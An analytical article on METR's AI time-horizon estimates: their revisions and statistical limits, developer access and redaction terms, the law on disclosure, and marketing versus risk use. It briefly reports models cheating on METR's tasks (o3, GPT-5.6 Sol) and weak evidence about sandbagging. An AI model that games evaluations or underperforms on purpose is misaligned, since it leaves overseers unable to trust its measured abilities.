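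A company-wide report doesn't decide whether a particular model may be released, and METR's combined conclusion doesn't show which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. Such a report also goes out of date quickly. METR published its findings 64 days after the assessment period ended. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons would have grown by about 40% in that time. METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and if developers keep releasing models at the current pace, the next report will cover models several generations newer.

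## How well the printed figures held up

System cards go out of date in a similar way, because each card gives one estimate from launch day and METR keeps revising its estimates. In January 2026 METR re-estimated several models on its enlarged task suite, and the estimated horizons of all three models in this table rose.

| Model | First estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
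| o3 | About 90 minutes (in its card) | 121 minutes | +34% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes (rounded to 2h15m in its card) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) | +56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (not in its card) | 320 minutes | +11% |

### New tasks and a corrected mistake

These estimates changed because METR had added many long tasks to its test and moved to new testing software. Some of the rise in GPT-5's estimate may also come from repairs to faulty tasks that had lowered its first estimate.

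METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were no longer publicly available and some that were far from the frontier at release. The new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes is within the range OpenAI printed, 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, so a careful reader of that card could have anticipated a revision of this size. The o3 card gave no interval, so its readers could not tell that a revision of a third would be unremarkable.

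The larger suite did little to narrow GPT-5's interval. In both versions the upper bound is about four times the lower one.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected what it called a regularization mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. It had published the higher figure 11 days earlier. Regularization penalizes extreme slopes when fitting a curve. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later for a model that passes most of the long tasks. That would explain why the correction lowered the estimate.

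The January figures in the table predate this correction, so the current figures may be slightly lower. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gives GPT-5's horizon as three hours, a rounded figure.

OpenAI does not appear to have amended a METR figure in any card. The GPT-5 card still gives about 2 hours 15 minutes, although OpenAI seems to have edited the card in April 2026, three months after METR's new estimate. Keeping the old number is reasonable, because a card should record what the company knew when it decided to launch. But a one-sentence dated note with the newer estimate would have helped anyone comparing GPT-5 with a later model measured on the new suite.

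### Too few long tasks

The enlarged suite became too easy almost immediately. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called it nearly saturated and said measuring stronger models would require even longer tasks.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than 12 times the lower bound, compared with about four times for GPT-5. As Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

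In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an interval for Opus 4.6 that contained all three numbers, so METR's data could not show whether a model released in February had already passed her median for December. She still concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

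### Estimated human times

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human task times used to calculate it. METR typically has about four human attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra says that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times, and that these tasks matter most for the newest models.

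*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from November (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in human completion times. This widened the intervals by only 14%, presumably because random errors largely cancel across many tasks.

Errors in the human task times don't cancel out if they are all in the same direction. METR's contractors differ a lot in speed, and if every human time were too long or every one too short by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to a little over eight hours.

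METR averages only the successful attempts, which probably biases its task lengths downward. Someone who works for ten hours and gives up has no effect on the average. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because its contractors start without the context that a regular worker would have. It isn't clear which error is larger, and the answer also depends on whether the horizon is meant to describe a newcomer's time or an experienced colleague's.

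The trend holds up much better. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too, so the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

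### The choice of curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one that all the models share:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log2 t)

Here t is the human time, α is the model's ability, β is a slope common to all models, and f is an increasing function estimated from the data. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is barely more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although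 both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better on held-out data.

Of the time horizons OpenAI printed, GPT-4.5's 30 minutes is the most sensitive to small differences in model ability. It is at the edge of a range where a slightly weaker model could have had a far shorter horizon. The estimates for o3 and later models lie above that range.

The 80% horizons were about 25 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. If a model's success rate stays close to 80% on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the exact task length at which it crosses 80% means little.

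The 50% estimate also depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon, whereas GPT-5's was 5.5 times. METR's curves give both models a success rate of about 85% on 15-minute tasks but put Opus 4.5 far ahead on long ones. This pattern may be real, but a few faulty short tasks or lucky long runs could also produce it. If Opus 4.5 had GPT-5's ratio, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly half of METR's estimate.

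METR had also tried giving every model the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this version beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Fitting the curves doesn't involve release dates, so it can't have produced the growth.

### Whether human time is the right scale

Other critics object to the measure itself. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first main complaint is that the tasks are contrived, with automatic scoring, few limits on resources, little penalty for mistakes and no other people or agents. His second is that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. He says METR is open about the first problem but less so about the second.

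As far as is known, METR has not answered Witkin directly, but the questions and answers on its tracker address much of the criticism. METR concedes the point about tidy tasks, and adds that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. That supports Witkin, although METR doesn't claim that the horizon applies to all work.

METR says that the contractors in its sample are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This answers a worry that they were incompetent, but it doesn't show that they are typical. If they are faster than most professionals, the horizons are too short for a typical professional.

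In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's problems but considers the basic premise flawed. He objects to measuring how hard a problem is for a machine by how long it takes a person. He also complains that METR's blog and tweets dropped the careful qualifications in its paper.

Marcus's objection to the premise is partly testable. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well across METR's suite, apart from the flat stretch. So the scale roughly works for these tasks, but their data can't show that it works for managing a team or choosing a research topic.

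### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help, which allows a rough comparison with real work.

| Human work that the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With rough midpoints of three and six hours (the geometric means are 2.8 and 5.7), METR's formula converts the March rates to a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and the October rates to about 2.2 hours. That implies a doubling about every five months, similar to METR's trend but from a much lower level. METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring.

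Much of the difference probably comes from whose hours each figure measures. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on real changes to METR's code. If OpenAI's 2.2 hours are those of a researcher who knows the project, they correspond to about 11 to 40 contractor hours. METR's recent estimates fall well within that range, so the two sets of figures may not conflict.

The measures also differ in how tasks are chosen. METR gives every model the same fixed set, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only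 these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 30% to 50%, the average success rate would rise from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the model.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a much harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes on Google's. He puts the horizons implied by METR's data at 33 and 41 times those values, and says the gap is growing.

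His comparison uses METR horizons he extrapolated from a general capability index, because METR had not measured the newest models. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR itself is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, which is still within the range that missing context could explain.

Naam's argument about growth is stronger. Extending the same two-point calculation to 80% success gives a horizon of about 13 minutes for March and 16 for October, an increase of less than a third in seven months. This is a long extrapolation from two success rates that are both below 50%. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI's agents are getting much better at finishing hard tasks and only slightly more reliable on easy ones. METR's statement that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends would then not hold for this kind of work.

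Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would prefer the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, a choice worded much like OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. They preferred the model even though the agents were failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Dependability may matter less to them than one would expect, since a fast agent that runs in many copies can be more useful than a reliable colleague. The survey is small and the choice hypothetical, but it suggests that even an accurate time horizon would be a poor guide to whether a model has reached High.

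### METR's harder tasks

Two days after OpenAI's report, METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new estimates continue the exponential growth for some capabilities.

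Longer tasks address the problem that made Opus 4.6's interval so wide, but they bring back the difficulty of timing people, because few will spend several weeks on a test. METR therefore has to estimate more of the human times, which makes the systematic errors that ErnestScribbler describes harder to check.

Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for automating research, which requires deciding what to test and whether an argument is good. Developers can train models on code and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but that is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more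 creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Some of OpenAI's researchers similarly told the company that its agents lack research taste and produce work that people must check closely before building on it. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded in 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, although analysis presumably needs more judgement. How easily a program can check the answer is probably only one of the things that affect how hard real work is for a model.

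### Which errors would have changed a conclusion

OpenAI didn't base any decision on the figures for GPT-4.5, o3 or o4-mini, so an error in them could not have changed one. An error could still mislead a reader who compared models. METR revised its o3 estimate by 31 minutes, about twice the 15-minute difference between o3 and o4-mini in their system card.

Only a large underestimate of GPT-5's horizon could have undermined METR's safety argument. Witkin and Naam say that horizons overstate what models can do in real work. If they are right, METR's conclusion about GPT-5 is better supported than it looked.

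Errors that could have made GPT-5's estimate too low are not large enough to bring its horizon up to the 40 hours at which METR would have started to worry. If the true horizon was eight hours, the top of the January interval, adding 47% for failed human attempts and then multiplying by 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times gives 27 hours. That is still well below 40, even though the calculation combines worst cases and probably counts some of the error twice.

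The argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had less margin for error. OpenAI's card repeated METR's view that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers METR considered. If the human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, those 20 hours would become 46, above METR's level of concern. METR's worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes would become about 31 hours, still below that level. Such an error could therefore have undermined the argument as OpenAI printed it, though probably not the forecast behind it.

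The margin had gone by Opus 4.6, because 40 hours lies well inside that model's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR nevertheless counted the model's horizon as evidence of low risk in May 2026. The March correction lowered the estimate by two and a half hours, which still left 40 hours inside the interval. Testing on more long tasks might have changed that.

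## Access, payment and the right to edit METR's text

METR can revise an estimate on its own tracker without asking anyone, but it has less freedom with information a developer shares before a launch. The developer decides what METR may see and has some say over what it may publish. These terms changed a lot between August 2025 and November 2026.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Study of Anthropic |
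|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Length of access | From four weeks before release | Not given in METR's post | Ten business days | About 11 weeks |
| Depth of access | Model, reasoning traces, answers to a checklist | Model with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, some internal incidents | Model, through Anthropic's API | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews |
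| Developer's rights over METR's text | Review and approval | Review and approval | Review and editing | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Text in the system card | Summary, with a longer METR report elsewhere | OpenAI's own summary of METR's post | METR's draft, with METR's sign-off on the final version | None |

### What OpenAI could block

METR evaluated GPT-5 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. At the start of its report, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and that this was not true of any other report on its website. OpenAI gave METR more information than before but also took more control over what METR could publish. METR accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, and again for Sol.

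In a footnote to its post on Sol, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review, and made no other change it considered problematic. But it says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

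This right covered much of the important information about Sol. METR judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been private and had led METR to the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it. A developer has less power to block a time-horizon estimate, because METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information and can measure a model's horizon again without the developer's help once the model is on sale.

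METR's assurance also covers only the changes it made after OpenAI's review. An evaluator that hopes for early access to the next model has some reason to soften its criticism from the start. There is no sign that METR did this, and its post on Sol was blunt about cheating, but outsiders can't rule it out.

### What a developer can leave out

A developer that can't rewrite a finding can still decide whether to publish it, how much of it to include and where to put it. OpenAI, for example, left METR's 40-hour level of concern out of the GPT-5 card, although it appears in METR's longer report.

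The longer report was also incomplete because, as Sato told readers, METR had redacted some material from it. OpenAI could therefore limit what readers of the card learned both when it approved METR's report and when it chose what to include in the card. Omissions from the card are less serious, because anyone can read METR's report and find the 40-hour level, while nobody outside the two organisations can recover the redacted material.

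Anthropic and METR handled Opus 5.5 differently. METR (2026) says it wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The sign-off is valuable because it prevented Anthropic from attributing wording to METR that METR had rejected. However, METR's only obvious remedy in a dispute would have been to withhold approval, and Anthropic might then have published the card without a METR section.

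METR also republished the Opus 5.5 card's text on its own site, so readers can't tell what Anthropic changed, if anything. With GPT-5 and Sol, they can compare OpenAI's summary with METR's account and see what OpenAI dropped. METR's approval of the Opus 5.5 text makes a serious distortion unlikely, but it doesn't show whether an earlier draft was more critical.

Anthropic had full control over the rest of the card. In the executive summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It adds, without naming the testers, that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR had written that its evaluation was preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic's sentence may well be accurate, but someone who reads only the summary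 could think an outside body had confirmed the threshold decision.

### Redactions in the November study

METR had much deeper access for its November study of Anthropic. About 2.5 full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes, two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met with the team frequently and gathered data for it. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

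In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

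This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's terms for Sol, as far as METR has described them. If a developer can remove evidence secretly, readers can't tell whether a report is short because the evaluator found little or because the developer cut a lot. Once METR can announce the cuts, Anthropic has to defend them in public, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish did. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, he wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

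METR could also publish conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. It wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the same redaction terms, and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

Readers can't evaluate the redacted evidence, even if they know it is missing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published evidence does. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what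 to make of it.

Heavy redaction was likely because METR was trying to identify the causes of faster progress, and Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Time horizons rarely raise this problem, because METR measures them with its own tasks and the result reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. As METR moves from measuring time horizons to studying research acceleration, its work becomes more relevant to Anthropic's threshold but relies more on trade secrets.

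### Employee-level access

On 15 October, while METR was still working on that study, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with narrower redaction rights. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

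That right is stronger than the right to disclose that a redaction exists, because a developer has a reason to redact less if the evaluator can call a redaction unjustified, even without revealing the redacted text. How much this protects METR depends on how Anthropic defines the categories. If "information that could help competitors" is one of them, the November study might have looked much the same under these terms.

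Anthropic gives employee-level access only to evaluators in the highest of its three tiers, and METR is the only one in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar publication rights. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Legally, METR's position with OpenAI over Sol was closer to SecureBio's position with Anthropic than to the one METR later had there.

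Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which asked for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

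### Payment

METR says it accepts no compensation for its work with developers, including all four cases in the table. KSL reports that donations fund the organisation. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. These are a benefit in kind because METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, although for the November study METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens to analyse the data.

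The tokens probably give developers little influence over METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably buy many of the tokens it needs. But it can't buy access to unreleased models, or to the raw reasoning and incident records that go with them. METR depends on developers mainly for that access, and refusing payment doesn't change this.

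### What the law requires developers to disclose

Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer to publish a time horizon.

The main duties in SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The company must also describe in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

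SB 53 doesn't require a company to invite an outside evaluator or publish its conclusions. A short statement of what METR did would probably meet the disclosure requirement, even without METR's estimate. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should deter a company from reporting the opposite of what an evaluator found, but omitting a detail such as METR's 40-hour level seems unlikely to break the rule.

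SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR obtained something similar by agreement in November. But the legal duty covers only the companies' own documents and gives METR no right to publish anything.

The EU code, published in July 2025, requires more of the companies that choose to sign it. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its choice of evaluator or justifies having none, and includes any available reports from evaluators. The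 public may get only a summary of the company's report, without sensitive commercial information.

The code lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, but it doesn't specify METR's measure or any task length. It also says evaluators should be able to keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to existing duties of confidentiality. A non-disclosure agreement like the one METR signed with OpenAI could therefore remove much of that control.

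### METR's case and the case for formal independence

METR defends these arrangements mainly by pointing to what it learns from them. Developers will share technical details only if they trust an evaluator not to pass them on, and METR considers it reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. Leaks are a real concern, as METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR also argues that evaluators and developers can more easily work out what a good evaluation involves without the friction of formal oversight.

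The record gives this argument some support, since voluntary cooperation has produced much better terms within three years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, too little access for a proper evaluation, and no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. By May 2026, for METR's report on four companies, participants could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

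However, developers granted each of these improvements and can presumably decline to renew them. An evaluator can't report on a model or company it isn't allowed to examine, even if it never softens its findings. OpenAI launched several models between Codex-Max and Sol without a METR estimate in their cards, and no rule required one. Experts cited in the Reuters story worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

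Anthropic compares its new arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. METR's staff, however, are at Anthropic by invitation, and their only power is to publish what they find. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can order it to change its behaviour.

Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so formal independence wouldn't necessarily give the public more to read. But somebody with power over the company would see the complete evidence. thezvi suggests a cruder way to achieve this, in which Congress would subpoena the full version of METR's November report. Officials could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors if Congress kept it secret.

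## Risk evidence or marketing: the cases compared

Even an evaluator with full control over its own report can't control what a developer later does with the number. The developer can use it to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, or to persuade customers that the model is better than the last one. Outsiders can rarely establish which of these a company had in mind, but they can check how it used the figure. Four questions help:

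- Did the developer tie the figure to a named threat or threshold?
- Did it print the confidence interval and the main limits of the measurement?
- Could a different value have changed a conclusion about danger?
- Did it use the figure to compare the model with rivals?

A figure is probably risk evidence if the developer ties it to a threat and a different value could have changed the conclusion. It is marketing if the developer uses it mainly to show that a model beats its rivals. Whether the developer reports an interval is less decisive, since an honest advertisement could include one. The table applies the questions to six launches.

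| Model | METR horizon in the card | Named threat or threshold? | Interval and limits? | Could another value have changed a conclusion? | Comparison with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 30 minutes | No | No interval, some limits | No sign of it | No, only with OpenAI's own models |
| o3 and o4-mini | About 90 and 75 minutes | Only catastrophic risk in general | No interval, several limits | No sign of it | Yes, in general terms |
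| GPT-5 | About 2h15m | Three threats | Both, but not the 40-hour level of concern | METR's conclusions, yes; OpenAI's rating, no sign of it | No, only with o3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 2h42m | Two threats | Both, but not the weakness of the sandbagging evidence | METR's conclusions, yes; OpenAI's rating, no sign of it | None apparent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not printed | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not printed | – | – | – | – |

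### What the developers did in their cards

OpenAI made little use of the GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini figures as either risk evidence or marketing. The only comparison with rivals is in the o3 and o4-mini card, which repeats METR's finding that both models were more capable than other public models. OpenAI probably didn't intend this comparison as marketing, even though it would suit an advertisement, because the same section describes o3 cheating on METR's tasks.

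The estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are the clearest cases of risk evidence, at least in METR's own conclusions. METR used both to argue that the models were weak, which is not a claim companies usually make to sell a product. OpenAI also included METR's view in the GPT-5 card that models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous tests, perhaps including extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

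The choice of comparisons in the GPT-5 card is more ambiguous. OpenAI printed o3's horizon but left out METR's 40-hour level of concern, so readers could see how much the model had improved but not how far it was from that level. A marketer would choose the same comparison, but OpenAI may have chosen it because METR's conclusion about further development is based on the step from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to hide the 40-hour level, which would have been reassuring. In the Codex-Max card, it did print a comparable figure, METR's 20-hour bound, which is about seven times the printed estimate.

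OpenAI's own ratings are much harder to connect to the horizons. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because it was uncertain whether the model had reached that threshold, it treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution and activated extra safeguards. For self-improvement, OpenAI named no horizon in any of these cards that would have prompted a similar response.

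OpenAI's best chance to advertise with a METR figure came with Sol. One of METR's three estimates was over 270 hours, 120 times the figure in the GPT-5 card, but OpenAI printed none of them. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't want METR's horizons for promotion. It isn't conclusive, because the largest estimate came from counting cheating as success, and METR had disowned all three. Leaving them out also meant OpenAI didn't have to show how badly an outside evaluator had failed to measure its flagship model.

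Anthropic reported no time horizon for Opus 5.5. METR has used the time horizons of earlier Claude models as risk evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, alongside early results from a test called MirrorCode.

A company can also advertise safety, which the four questions do not account for. Anthropic's remark that external testing agreed with its verdict on Opus 5.5 concerns risk, and so does OpenAI's launch-day report that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised scope in a test. Both would also appeal to a cautious business customer.

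### Launch announcements

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5, in August 2025, gave customers other numbers, including a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software fixes. That score came from the default setting. For the system card, OpenAI ran the same benchmark but let the model write at greater length than customers could select at the time. Both choices make sense because a safety test should bring out as much ability as possible, while customers want to know how the product performs as sold.

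For the card, OpenAI used only the 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems that it had validated on its own systems. If the launch score came from the same subset, counting the other 23 as failures would lower it to about 71.5%. The launch score is also uncertain by roughly four points either way because it depends on which problems happen to be in the set.

That is still far more precise than GPT-5's horizon, which may be one reason to advertise a benchmark score instead. Rivals publish scores on the same benchmarks, so customers can compare them on launch day, while METR often publishes its estimate weeks later. A horizon is also awkward to advertise because a two-hour horizon means the model fails about half of two-hour tasks.

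In November 2025, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 24-hour running time rather than METR's time-horizon estimate, though the estimate might seem a natural selling point for a model built for long jobs. The running time was a much larger number, and it is also relevant to a customer who wants to leave an agent working overnight.

### One number for two audiences

A time horizon could help keep developers honest, but only if regulators and customers see the same number. A low figure reassures regulators and a high one attracts customers, so a company that distorted it in either direction would hurt its standing with one of the two groups. With Codex-Max, however, customers saw 24 hours and readers of the system card saw 2 hours 42 minutes. With GPT-5, customers saw that the model fixed three-quarters of a set of software problems, while the card also reported that it solved 2% of the problems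 that had delayed OpenAI's own research. A company can give each audience the number that suits it without saying anything false, and all four of these numbers may well be accurate.

A sceptic could add that system cards are partly promotional. OpenAI opens the GPT-5 card by saying the models outperform their predecessors, answer faster and have improved most noticeably at writing, coding and health. Investors use the cards as well. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) takes Opus 5.5's score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, from Anthropic's system card. On this view, any figure that rises with each launch advertises progress wherever it appears, and METR's name makes the time-horizon figure more credible.

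A safety figure can help to sell a model, but readers can check where the developer put it and what the developer concluded from it. OpenAI put its promotional claims for GPT-5 at the top of the system card and METR's estimate at the end of the self-improvement section. METR used that estimate, 2 hours 15 minutes, to argue that GPT-5 is far too weak to survive on its own, and OpenAI printed the argument. The same figure could also support the claim that GPT-5 handles tasks 50% longer than o3's.

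Missing figures are a better reason for suspicion. A developer that wanted to look safe would print low horizons and leave out high ones. Between the Codex-Max card in November 2025 and the second Sol card in July 2026, OpenAI apparently printed no METR horizon for its leading models. METR's estimates for those models ranged from under six hours to over 270 hours, depending on the model and the scoring rule. Someone who relied on the cards alone would have seen no horizon longer than 2 hours 42 minutes. The innocent explanation is that METR apparently had no reliable estimate for any of these models when they launched.

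### Anthropic's share offering

Investors have more reason than most customers to care how quickly models improve. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer its shares to the public. It sold the shares on 18 November at $83 each, according to FutureSearch, and raised $81.3 billion.

Journalists and analysts who read Anthropic's IPO filing mostly reported sums of money. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports the claimed reduction relative to Opus 5 and the number of customers who spend more than $100,000, about 11,900. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* begins with an outside estimate, which Anthropic considers probably too low, that AI's cumulative economic impact will reach $22.5 trillion by 2031.

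A buyer may find cost per task more useful than METR's time horizon, which leaves cost out. A model with twice the horizon is not necessarily a better purchase if each task costs ten times as much. FutureSearch puts the price of a million output tokens at $20 for Opus 5.5, down 20% from $25 for earlier Opus models. If output tokens made up the whole bill, Opus 5.5 would also have to use a quarter fewer of them per task to save customers 40%.

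A time horizon would also be weak support for the largest claim. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and sees its near-term opportunity in making them more productive. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is only a small part of knowledge work. Cabot Wealth was impressed by the software, cybersecurity and life sciences results in Anthropic's own customer stories, but not by those from other parts of the economy.

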